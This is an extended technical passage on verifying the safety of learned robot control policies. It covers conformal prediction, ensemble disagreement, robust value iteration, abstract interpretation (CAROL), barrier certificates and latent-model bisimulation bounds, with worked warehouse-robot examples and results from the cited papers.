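*Conformal prediction* bounds the errors of any predictor using the size of its errors on data it was not trained on. The survey *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in checking robot policies. The standard version, *split* conformal prediction, divides the data into two parts, one for training the model and one for calibration.

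Suppose the engineers have trained the model and fixed the policy, and keep 99 further episodes for calibration. For each episode, they use the model to predict the robot's path from the real starting state and record the largest distance between the predicted and real positions at any step. For α = 0.05, they then take the distance in position (99+1)(1−0.05), which is the 95th smallest. If that distance is 40 centimetres, a new episode will stay within 40 centimetres of its predicted path with probability at least 95%.

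The proof ranks the new episode's distance among the calibration distances. If the new episode comes from the same source as the others, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It falls in one of the first 95 with probability 95%, and then it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration distance. This holds regardless of how the model works or how the errors are distributed. For α = 0.05, at least 19 calibration episodes are needed. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list and the margin is infinite. For α = 0.01, the minimum is 99.

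If the predicted path stays more than 40 centimetres from every shelf and person, the real path can touch one only when it leaves the margin, which happens in at most 5% of episodes. The engineers measured the error over a whole episode, so they don't have to add up δ over 100 steps. This is why 99 episodes can give a useful guarantee, whereas the table needed 300 million samples. However, the guarantee is much narrower, because it covers only one policy in one set of conditions.

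Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) build a verifier on this principle in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They put a conformal interval around each prediction of a neural network and calculate every state the system could reach if each step stayed within its interval. The policy passes if all these states are safe. Calibrating a separate interval for each step takes a lot of data. To keep the total failure rate to 5% over 100 steps, each interval may fail only 0.05% of the time, which requires at least 1,999 calibration samples. Ma and colleagues instead calibrate a single score for each episode, its largest weighted error. The weights allow wider intervals at steps where the model is less accurate. The method does not assume that the environment is smooth, and they tested it on seven control problems, including lane following and drone flight.

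The promised 95% is an average over both the calibration data and the new episode, so it combines two percentages that a guarantee should state separately, the share of future episodes covered and the confidence in that coverage. The true coverage for a particular set of 99 episodes may be higher or lower, and about one set in twenty gives a margin that covers less than 91% of future episodes. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 95% of future episodes can use the second-largest of the 99 distances instead of the fifth-largest.

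The coverage guarantee is also an average over situations. If 5% of episodes take place during a busy shift, the margin may hold in every quiet episode and fail in every busy one. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example and prove that engineers can restore the guarantee for groups such as shifts if they define the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. Coverage also doesn't restrict what happens in the 5% of cases where the margin fails. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) distinguishes a region that contains most of the probability from one that is geometrically accurate. A region can contain 95% of the robot's real paths and still leave out a distant corner that the robot sometimes reaches.

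### Why a new policy breaks the promise

The argument about ranks holds only if the episodes are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 episodes is equally likely. Independent episodes with the same policy in the same conditions are exchangeable, but episodes from a new policy generally aren't exchangeable with those from the old one. Suppose the model's path error stays within the margin in 95% of episodes in the main aisles but exceeds it on every trip through the shortcut. If the old policy never used the shortcut and the new one uses it in half of all episodes, coverage falls from 95% to 47.5%.

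The environment may also react to the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a car and a pedestrian. Engineers record how people cross in front of a slow car and calculate a safety margin from the data. The margin allows the car to drive faster, but people cross differently in front of a faster car, so the margin no longer applies. Recalibrating changes the margin, which changes the driving again.

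One solution is to assume a limit on how much people's paths can change when the policy does. If changing the car's controls by one unit moves a pedestrian by at most two metres, a change of 0.1 units requires an extra 20 centimetres of margin. The car then drives with the new policy, and the engineers recalibrate on the results. The method needs a first policy that is already safe, fresh data after each update and a known limit on how strongly people react. That limit is again a smoothness assumption, which conformal prediction did not need while the policy stayed the same.

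A more general correction uses the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors. If this distance is 0.1, coverage of 95% can fall as low as 85%. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) extends this idea by weighting each calibration sample, with more weight on samples from conditions like the new ones. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance instead, and its guarantees weaken gradually as conditions change. All these corrections require an estimate of how much the error distribution has changed, which is hard to get before the new policy has run.

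*When Environments Shift* (2026) tries to fill this gap with synthetic data. A generative model of the kind used for images produces examples of how people might move in the new conditions, and conformal prediction adds a margin for the remaining difference. In simulation, the coverage was reliable in both familiar and new environments. But the paper leaves for future work the case where people react to the robot. The safety margins also tend to grow, because allowing for a shift between training and deployment typically makes conformal guarantees more conservative (Hashemi, 2025, *PCA-DDReach*).

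### Disagreement between models

For many learned models, engineers use a simpler signal of error. They train an *ensemble*, usually about five models that differ in their random starting values or the order of their training data, and measure how much the models' predictions differ. The models learn to make similar predictions where data is plentiful but extrapolate differently where it is scarce, so disagreement suggests that the prediction is unreliable.

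But disagreement among models can't reveal an error they all share. *Reduced-Order Models* calls the variance of an ensemble "a diagnostic, not a certificate". Five models trained only on data from the night shift will all predict that the shortcut is clear. The same happens if every model lacks a relevant input or is too simple to represent the environment. Disagreement measures only the uncertainty from fitting limited data with a given type of model.

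How well disagreement between models predicts their error also depends on the actions used to test them. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) studied five versions of a model that predicts compressed features of images of a simulated running robot. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and so resembled the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, or almost no correlation. Two other types of model, tested on a mix of conditions, gave correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking of errors for the first type of model but worsened it for the other two.

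Disagreement between a model's predictors can rank its errors well but badly underestimate their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. RWM-U has five predictors and penalises policies where they disagree. On 20 recorded stretches of walking, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. If disagreement were the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, 68% of the errors would be smaller than it, but only 16% were after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 over 100 steps, so a single correction factor can't fix the scale.

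The design of RWM-U's ensemble is part of the cause. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they make many of the same mistakes. The software also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at each step, which stops their differences from growing with the error. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. On episodes that the models had not seen, three independently trained models reached 48%, compared with 42% for five that shared parameters, but this was still below the target. The evidence comes from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train any policies, so the effect on a policy's safety is unknown.

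Conformal prediction can supply the missing scale if engineers calibrate the ratio of error to disagreement instead of the error itself. The margin then widens as the models disagree more. Singh tested a version of this with a separate multiplier for each horizon. On RWM-U's published model, multipliers calculated from nine episodes brought coverage on the tenth to within ten percentage points of the 68% target at every horizon. Larger errors were still too common, as doubling the corrected disagreement should have covered 95% of errors over 100 steps but covered 84%.

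The correction was less dependable for models that Singh trained and then tested on unseen episodes. Pooled over all the tests, coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target. But a stricter test checked each multiplier, held-out stretch and horizon separately, and coverage was acceptable in only 72 of 180 cases. The pooled coverage was close to target because margins too wide in some cases offset margins too narrow in others.

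## How is a bound on the policy computed once the error is known?

The coupling bound takes a proof for one model and adds an allowance for the model's error. Engineers can often get a lower failure bound by including the error in the proof itself. They find the policy's highest failure probability across the uncertainty set, which contains every environment the data have not ruled out. This maximum bounds the real failure probability at the set's confidence level. The set is infinite, so they cannot find the maximum by checking each environment separately.

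### Robust value iteration

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces each row of transition probabilities with a set of possible rows. For the warehouse robot, the set for state s and action a contains every distribution within a total variation distance δ(s, a) of the model's row. *Robust value iteration* then repeats the backward calculation that gave the robot's 1% failure probability, but uses the worst row in each set:

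u_k(s) = max Σ P(s′) u_{k−1}(s′), over all P within δ(s, π(s)) of the model's row for s and π(s).

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), explains a simple procedure for finding this maximum. The procedure sorts the next states by value and moves as much probability as the set allows from the best to the worst. Here, it moves δ of probability from the next state with the lowest collision risk to the one with the highest. If the lowest-risk state has probability less than δ, the remainder comes from the state with the next-lowest risk.

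Suppose the robot is at the entrance to an aisle and δ is 0.001. The table shows one round of the calculation, first with no restriction on the next state and then given that the robot can't collide in one step from there.

| Next state | Later collision risk | Probability in the model | Worst case | Worst case if a collision can't come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle clear | 0.8% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
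| Aisle blocked | 1.5% | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Forklift close by | 4% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Collision | 100% | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| **Average risk** | | **0.920%** | **1.019%** | **0.923%** |

Without the restriction, the error adds almost exactly δ to the risk, as in the coupling bound. The restriction reduces this to about δ/31, because the worst remaining outcome is only a few percentage points riskier than the best.

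Over a whole episode the difference can be large. In a simplified warehouse, a robot on open floor has a 1% chance per step of coming close to a forklift, and from there a 1% chance of colliding before it returns to open floor. It collides in about 1% of 100-step episodes. With δ = 0.001, the coupling bound is 10.5%. Robust value iteration gives 10.4% if a collision can follow any state, but only 1.2% if the robot must first come close to a forklift. Assuming that it must requires evidence, such as the robot's top speed and the range of its sensors.

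The method also benefits when errors differ between rows, because it uses only the rows for actions that the policy takes. After 20 uneventful trips through the shortcut, the error bound for that row was 0.61. The worst case therefore moves 61% of the probability to a collision, so a policy that takes the shortcut gets a failure bound of at least 61%. The error in that row doesn't affect the bound for a policy that never takes the shortcut. Engineers don't need to know in advance which states the policy visits in the real warehouse, because the calculation follows the policy through the worst environment in the set.

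This protection is lost under the assumption that all environments in the set have the same possible transitions. Suilen and colleagues note that many algorithms require this assumption. If the model gives a collision in the shortcut a probability of zero, so does every environment in such a set, and the bound leaves out the risk of that collision. The calculation over a fixed number of steps doesn't need this assumption.

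The bound holds whenever the set contains the real environment. It is exact for the set if the worst row can be chosen separately for every state and action, and again at each step. Researchers call a set that allows separate choices for each state and action *rectangular*. If the same unknown wheel slip affects every aisle, a rectangular set includes impossible warehouses where the wheels slip left in one aisle and right in the next, so the bound still holds but is looser. Tracking such dependencies takes a lot of computation, because evaluating a policy over a general non-rectangular set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large cases.

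Rectangular total variation sets are much easier. For the robot, the calculation takes 100 rounds, and each round sorts ten numbers per state for ten states. For discounted returns over unlimited runs with a fixed discount factor, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* that an algorithm can find a fixed policy's exact worst case in a number of arithmetic operations that grows polynomially with the number of states. They measure error as twice the total variation distance. If the sets instead use the ordinary straight-line distance between rows, deciding whether the value passes a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm.

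The number of states is the main obstacle. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers often use as a test, has a state of 11 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just ten intervals gives 100 billion states.

### Carrying sets of states through neural networks

When the policy and the model are both neural networks, *abstract interpretation* handles many states at once instead of listing them. It represents them with a simple shape, usually a *box* with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. The computer passes this box through the policy to get a box of possible actions, then passes both boxes through the model to get a box of possible next states. If no box contains a failure state, no run that starts in the first box fails in the model.

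Most of a network consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. For a weighted sum, the centre of the new box is the weighted sum of the old centres, and its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For a ReLU, applying the function to the two old limits gives the new ones. The final box contains every value that the network could produce, but it may contain others.

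*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, gives a small example. A system starts at s = 1, and its policy chooses an action a equal to the state it observes. The next state is s + a plus random noise that averages zero, and the reward is s + a. An attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, so the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Leaving out the noise, the next state lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second action between 1 and 3. Adding the lower limits of the two rewards gives an average return of at least 4 over two steps, compared with 6 without an attack.

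The computation accounts for model error by widening the box after each step. If the prediction of the next state in this example could be off by 0.1, the state's lower limit would fall to 1.4, the second action's lower limit to 0.9, and the guaranteed return to 3.8.

Boxes tend to grow from step to step. Part of the growth is real, because errors and attacks accumulate. The rest occurs because a box doesn't record how the variables it bounds are related. Suppose the robot is up to one metre from the centre of an aisle and halves its distance at every step. Its policy is a = −0.5s and its next state is s + a. The box for s runs from −1 to 1 and the box for a from −0.5 to 0.5, so adding them gives −1.5 to 1.5. This includes the case where the robot is on the right and also steers right, which this policy never does. After ten steps, the robot is within a millimetre of the centre, but the box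 extends almost 58 metres on either side. Methods that use more computation track some of these relationships and produce much tighter boxes.

Training can also make a policy easier to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a policy until a verifier can prove it safe for one step, then for two, and so on. Each extra step adds another copy of the policy and model networks to the calculation, which loosens the bounds. The method therefore saves regions that came close to failing and keeps training on them. It also divides the starting states into small boxes and trains additional policies for the boxes where the first policy can't be verified. In five driving and drone tasks, the verifier could prove these policies safe for up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods achieved. But the method treats the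 learned model as exact, so its guarantees are relative to that model and don't account for model error.

### CAROL

Yang and colleagues' system, CAROL, does include such an allowance. It protects against an attacker who alters the policy's observations but not the real state, and so also against sensor noise of limited size.

During training, CAROL repeatedly runs the policy in the environment, fits a neural network model to the recorded steps and improves the policy on data generated by the model. It also uses boxes to calculate the lowest return that an attacker could cause in the model, and penalises the policy when this is too far below its normal return. During training, this calculation covers only one step ahead and roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step. After training, CAROL uses the same method to evaluate longer runs.

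The environment and the model must both have normally distributed noise that doesn't depend on the state. CAROL can then draw the noise at random, use a box to cover everything the attacker might do under that noise, and average the lowest returns over N runs to get W, which assumes a worst-case attacker but not worst-case noise. The model error at each step is at most ε with probability at least 1−q, so CAROL widens every predicted box by ε to account for it.

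The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−α, the policy's expected return over T steps under the strongest allowed attack is at least

W − √(v/(αN)) − (1 − (1−q)^T) C,

where v is the variance of the lowest returns. The second term accounts for the limited number of sampled runs. The third covers runs in which the model error exceeds ε at some step. C limits the loss in those runs:

C = L_r (1+L_π) d · (x^T + (1−x)T − 1) / (1−x)², with x = L_E L_π.

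Here d is the largest model error anywhere, and L_r, L_π and L_E limit how quickly the reward, the policy's action and the model's prediction can change. When x is above 1, C grows exponentially with T.

This constant appears too small for some systems. The product L_E L_π accounts for a deviation in the state only through its effect on the policy's action, but the state also affects the next state directly. For a policy that always takes the same action, L_π is zero, so the formula implies that deviations never grow, even in an environment that doubles them at every step. The factor L_f(1+L_π) in Timor and colleagues' bound includes both effects.

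Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They estimated ε from data gathered by random policies and chose the value that covered 90% of the errors, so q was 0.1. The trained policy may visit states where the model is less accurate. Even if 90% of the errors there are still within ε, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 65% over 10 steps and 88% over 20, so the third term of the theorem applies almost in full. The certified returns in the experiments are values of W averaged over 25 starting states, without subtracting the theorem's other two terms. They show what CAROL can prove when the model error stays below ε, but they are weaker evidence about the environment than the full theorem would provide.

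With that qualification, CAROL achieved higher certified returns than MBPO, the method it builds on, which has no protection against attacks. But the certified runs were short. The bounds were no longer useful at 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, whereas a full episode can last 1,000. The attacks covered by the certificates were also 13 to 19 times smaller than those used in training. Setting the model error to zero raised the certified returns but did not change the general pattern much, which suggests that the growth of the boxes was the larger problem.

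CAROL also had higher certified returns than two other robust training methods, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, neither of which relies on simulated attacks alone. All the policies were evaluated in the same five models, which had been trained on data from random policies. At a single step, SA-PPO limits how far an attack can change the policy's action, and RADIAL-PPO limits the damage to its training objective. Both methods did worse than CAROL over whole runs, which neither was designed to certify.

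The ranking was different under a real attack, which searches for the observation that most changes the policy's action. The table gives the average return over 100 full episodes, without and with this attack at the strength used in training.

| Task | CAROL | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,290 / 3,201 | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 |
| Ant | 5,697 / 5,362 | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 |
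| HalfCheetah | 5,822 / 3,962 | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,686 / 3,410 |
| Walker2d | 3,784 / 3,774 | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 |

CAROL had the highest return under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, but SA-PPO was slightly ahead on Hopper and clearly ahead on Walker2d. Most differences between CAROL and the better of its two robust rivals were smaller than the variation between episodes. So policies with much better certificates did not consistently do better against this attack. In the examples Yang and colleagues plotted, the gap between the certified return and the return under attack widened with the number of steps. They can't tell how much of this widening comes from loose bounds and how much from an attack that misses the worst case.

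### Barriers and supermartingales

Boxes have to follow the policy step by step. A *barrier certificate* covers a long run with a condition on single steps. It is a function B that gives each state a danger score and satisfies three conditions:

- B(s) is at least 0 everywhere.
- B(s) is at least 1 in every failure state.
- From any other state, the average score after one step is no higher than the current score: E[B(s′) | s] ≤ B(s).

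The probability that the policy ever fails is then at most B(s₀), the score of the starting state. If each run stops when it first fails, the average score can't rise above B(s₀). Failed runs score at least 1 and the others at least 0, so the share of runs that have failed can't exceed B(s₀) either. The score is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, and the bound is a case of *Ville's inequality*. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a continuous-time version. If the certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least β in every unsafe state, the system reaches its goal before an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

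Suppose the robot starts 5 centimetres from a wall at the edge of an open yard. At each step its policy moves it away by 0.5 centimetres on average, with a normally distributed slip of standard deviation 1 centimetre. The function B(x) = e^(−x), where x is the distance from the wall in centimetres, satisfies all three conditions, and its average stays constant from one step to the next. The robot's chance of ever hitting the wall is therefore at most e^(−5), or 0.67%.

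To account for model error, engineers require the third condition to hold in every environment in the uncertainty set. If the average movement could be as low as 0.4 centimetres, e^(−x) no longer meets the condition, but e^(−0.8x) does. The bound rises to 1.8% and still holds for a run of any length. In the original model, the new score falls by about 8% per step on average, and this margin allows for the error.

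A certificate without slack gives a weaker result. If its scores lie between 0 and 1, a total variation error of δ can raise the average score by up to δ at each step. The failure probability over n steps is then at most B(s₀) + nδ, where nδ is the same allowance that simple coupling gives. This bound eventually exceeds 100% as n grows, so it gives no guarantee for an unlimited run.

In a bounded area, whether a system can stay safe forever also depends on the noise. Normally distributed slips can be arbitrarily large, so a robot that must stay inside a fixed rectangle will eventually leave it. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies disturbances of limited size whose distribution is unknown. It proves that a system can remain in a bounded safe region forever with positive probability only if the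 region contains a smaller set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Finding this set requires the system's equations and the range of the disturbances, but no data. The method then uses recorded disturbances to bound the chance that the system reaches the set safely within a fixed time. The result has both a confidence level and a failure probability, and it assumes that the equations are exact.

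Certificates can also handle an error that is the same everywhere, which rectangular sets can't. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats unknown quantities, such as a constant wheel slip, as extra parts of the state that never change. An ordinary certificate for this larger system covers every value of the unknowns. In the paper's main example, one number describes the position, two unknown parameters affect how it changes, and the goal is to reach a target zone with probability at least 90%. However, the paper's algorithm may produce a policy whose actions depend on the unknown values. Engineers who don't know the slip can't use that policy, so they need a certificate for one policy that works for all the values.

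If the unknowns come from a model learned from data, the certificate itself can be tested. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) draws many plausible models from a Bayesian analysis of the recorded data and builds a candidate certificate from them. If the candidate also passes on a fresh set of plausible models, it is valid for the real system with high probability. This conclusion depends on the analysis's initial assumptions about the system.

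The difficult part is finding B and proving that its conditions hold at infinitely many states. For systems described by polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial B and prove each condition by writing a suitable expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of variables. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 35 coefficients in 3 variables but 1,820 in 12. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) used this approach on a simplified car, an oscillator and a quadrotor, with moving obstacles for the oscillator and quadrotor, and ran simulations over 10 steps. Certificates that could change over time gave tighter bounds than earlier methods.

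A neural network can represent more complicated certificates, but a low training error doesn't prove that the conditions hold between the training points. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) therefore train on whole sets of states, using bounds like those in abstract interpretation. A training loss of zero then proves that the certificate is valid for the given equations. For certificates without such a proof, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) checks the third condition against the steps the system actually takes, and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen level. An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, though the monitor can also miss a wrong certificate.

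A valid barrier gives a sound bound, but the bound can be far above the real failure probability if the search finds a poor function. The tightest possible score for a state is the failure probability from that state, which the backward calculation finds exactly for a small table. A certificate gives an upper bound on that probability that is easier to check. If the search finds no certificate, the policy may still be safe.

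## Can the method handle images and continuous states?

The exact calculation for the warehouse robot needs a list of every state, which no one can write for a robot that steers by camera. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels consists of 128 numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10^128 cells. To get around this, researchers mainly either compress the whole environment into a small model that a computer can check exhaustively, or keep hand-written equations of motion and learn only a substitute for the camera.

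### Compressing the environment

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. They run it and use the recorded steps to train a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. Here the code is a string of bits, so 9 bits allow 512 codes. Each code becomes a state in a *latent model*, a small Markov decision process with its own rewards and transition probabilities. The same training produces a simplified copy of the policy that takes only the code as input.

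The copy can run in both the real environment and the latent model. In the real environment, the encoder turns each observation into a code, and the copy chooses an action for that code. In the latent model, each action leads directly from one code to another, and the backward calculation gives the copy's exact failure probability. The guarantee covers only the copy, so engineers have to deploy the copy instead of the original policy.

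A few bits of each code hold labels such as "collision", taken directly from the real state, so two real states with the same code always have the same labels. However, engineers must supply the rule that assigns the labels, and recognising a failure may be difficult for a robot that sees only images.

### Bisimulation distance

Two states are *bisimilar* if they have the same labels and rewards, and if every action leads from both of them to equivalent states with the same probabilities. A policy that treats bisimilar states identically will do equally well from either. Bisimilarity is too strict a condition for learned models, which are never exactly right. The *bisimulation distance* measures how far two states are from being bisimilar under a given policy. It is the largest difference between them across a broad family of discounted quantities, including the discounted probability of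 reaching a failure. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

Nobody can calculate this distance directly in an unknown continuous environment, but two measurable errors limit it. The *reward loss* L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the latent model's reward. The *transition loss* L_P is the average total variation distance between the real distribution of the next code and the latent model's prediction. Both averages are over the states that the copy visits in the real environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, give the bound in this form:

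average distance between a real state and its code ≤ (L_R + γL_P) / (1−γ).

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and that the environment keeps returning to the same set of states. Tasks that restart after each episode meet the second condition. For properties that depend only on labels, such as collisions, the bound doesn't include the reward loss and is γL_P/(1−γ), where L_P is the transition loss. With γ = 0.99, this is 99 times the transition loss. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if the transition loss is below about 0.01.

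To estimate the transition loss, engineers run the copy in the real environment. At each step they take the probability that the latent model assigned to the code that came next and subtract it from 1, then they average the results. By Hoeffding's inequality, log(4/α)/(2ε²) steps are enough to estimate both averages to within ε with confidence 1−α. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and α = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps for a state space of any size. The table for the warehouse robot needed 300 million samples because it bounded the error of every row, and to a precision of 0.001. As before, the inequality doesn't strictly apply to steps from the same episode, because they aren't independent.

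Like the earlier estimate of the average Wasserstein distance, this estimate can be far too high when the environment is random. If the next code is equally likely to be either of two codes and the latent model predicts those probabilities exactly, the true transition loss is zero but the estimate is 1/2.

Some of the loss is real, because compression discards detail. If a robot rolls steadily down an aisle and one code covers two metres of floor, the robot keeps the same code for several steps. The code doesn't record where the robot is within those two metres, so the latent model can only give a probability of staying and a probability of leaving, even though the motion is predictable.

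### Rare states

An average can hide a large error in a state that the policy seldom visits. Delgrange and colleagues therefore add a bound for individual states. If the policy spends a share ξ(s) of its time in state s, that state contributes ξ(s) times its own distance to the average. Its distance is then at most the average divided by ξ(s). For two real states s₁ and s₂ with the same code, adding their distances to that code gives

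distance between s₁ and s₂ ≤ (L_R + γL_P)/(1−γ) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)).

This bound matters because the learned model treats two states with the same code as identical. If one state is a clear aisle and the other contains a half-hidden forklift, giving them the same code is a mistake, and the bound should limit how serious that mistake can be.

But the bound is weakest for rarely visited states, where accidents are likely to begin. Suppose the average distance is at most 0.001, which would be an excellent result, and the robot meets the half-hidden forklift once in 10,000 steps. The bound on that state's distance from its code is then 10, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To lower the bound to 0.01, engineers would need an average distance of at most 10⁻⁶, and so a transition loss of about 10⁻⁸ when γ is 0.99. In a continuous space, any exact state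 usually has a probability of zero, so the bound is infinite.

Collecting more data from the same policy doesn't remove the problem, because a good policy avoids dangerous states and so keeps ξ(s) small there. The losses also apply only to the copy that produced the data. Delgrange describes current estimates of this kind as conservative and often static, since they assume that the data distribution stays the same while the policy changes.

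### What the experiments measured

The 2021 experiments used five standard simulated control tasks, with the simulator serving as the real environment. The latent models had 9 to 16 bits, or 512 to 65,536 states. The copies eventually matched the original policies' returns, and the reward loss stayed low, but the transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most cases.

The autoencoder was also hard to train because it tended to leave most of its codes unused, a failure known as *posterior collapse*. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, one version ended up using only two codes. Preventing this took extra terms in the training objective, a schedule for phasing them out and a special way of selecting training data.

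The 2023 method, the *Wasserstein auto-encoded* decision process, includes the two losses from the bound in its training objective, whereas the earlier method minimised a stand-in based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The new version also corrects a flaw in how the latent model predicts codes. Suppose a system moves to a goal or to an unsafe state with equal probability, and each outcome has its own bit. A model that predicts the bits independently assigns probability 1/4 to a state that is both goal and unsafe, and another 1/4 to a state that is neither. The 2023 model predicts each bit from the ones before it, so it can learn that the two outcomes never occur together.

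These changes made training up to ten times faster, and the copies again recovered the original performance and sometimes exceeded it. The table gives the results for the copy that Delgrange and colleagues selected in each task. The last two columns show the bound for labelled events, calculated from the measured loss, and the discounted failure probability that they verified in the latent model.

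| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Gap in return | Bound on the error in failure probability | Verified failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 3.7 | 40 | 3.2% |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 38 | 0% |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 2.2 | 64 | 0.2% |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 13 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 4.3 | 53 | 3.5% |

The verified failure values are exact for the latent models, but the bound is far above 1 in every task, so they give no guarantee about the real environment. The transition losses would have to be between 13 and 64 times smaller for the theorem to limit the real failure probability.

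The gap in return is more favourable. It compares the copy's average return in the task with its exact return in the latent model, both from the starting state. With rewards in the range that the theorem requires, returns can differ by up to 100, so the gaps of 0.04 to 4.3 are small and suggest that the models are much better than the bound can show. But this is a test result for five selected policies, and it measures return, whereas the verified property is failure.

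Discounting also makes the failure values look smaller. When γ is 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a failure, and one at step 300 counts as 0.05. A policy that failed at step 300 of every episode would therefore have a failure value below 5%. In MountainCar and Acrobot, failure means not reaching the goal by the end of the episode, so discounting greatly affects how to interpret the 0% and 0.2%.

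The tasks are also small, with at most eight numbers in the state. Delgrange and colleagues report that it is laborious to copy policies that are very sensitive to noise, as in robotics simulations.

### Planning room by room

A long task can be split into parts that are easier to model. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, again use a robot that delivers a package in a warehouse. Engineers know which rooms connect, but not how forklifts and workers move inside a room. The method trains one policy for each exit direction, along with a latent model. Each policy learns directly from the latent model's codes, so the method doesn't need to make a separate copy of the policy.

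A planner then chooses which exit to aim for in each room. It works on a much smaller decision process whose states are the doors through which the robot can enter. For each entry door and exit, the latent model gives the discounted probability of leaving by that exit without an accident. The planner multiplies these values along a route. If the robot safely crosses two rooms in three steps each, their discount factors multiply to γ³ · γ³ = γ⁶, the same as for one six-step journey. The planner has to track the entry door because a policy that is safe from one side of a room may hit an obstacle from the other.

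The paper also bounds the error from the start of an episode, which is what an operator cares about most. The policy returns to the reset state once per episode, so dividing the average error by the frequency of that state multiplies it by the average episode length. The error in the discounted probability of success is at most

L_P × (average episode length) / (1−γ).

For episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, this is 10,000 times the transition loss.

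Extending the guarantee from rooms to the whole map needs two further conditions. The training in each room must cover every state that the robot can reach there when it follows the plan. Engineers also need a model of how the robot enters each room, including where the moving obstacles are at that moment. An earlier version, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024), describes how the researchers let the trained policies wander through the map at random and fitted a network to the situations they met at the doors. The error in the discounted probability of success for the whole map is then at most

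(L_I + K × average L_P of the rooms) × (average episode length) / (1−γ),

where L_I is the error in the entry model and an episode now covers the whole journey. The paper proves that the constant K exists but gives no value for it, so the theorem shows that better room models lead to better plans without giving a number for any particular plan.

The experiments used a grid world with moving adversaries and a map in the video game Doom. In Doom, the policy's input was a single frame plus the agent's speed, angle and health. A standard algorithm trained on the whole nine-room grid struggled to learn the task. The room-by-room method needed only four policies, one per direction, and reused them without further training when the researchers added rooms and adversaries.

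| Environment | Episodes that reached the target | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
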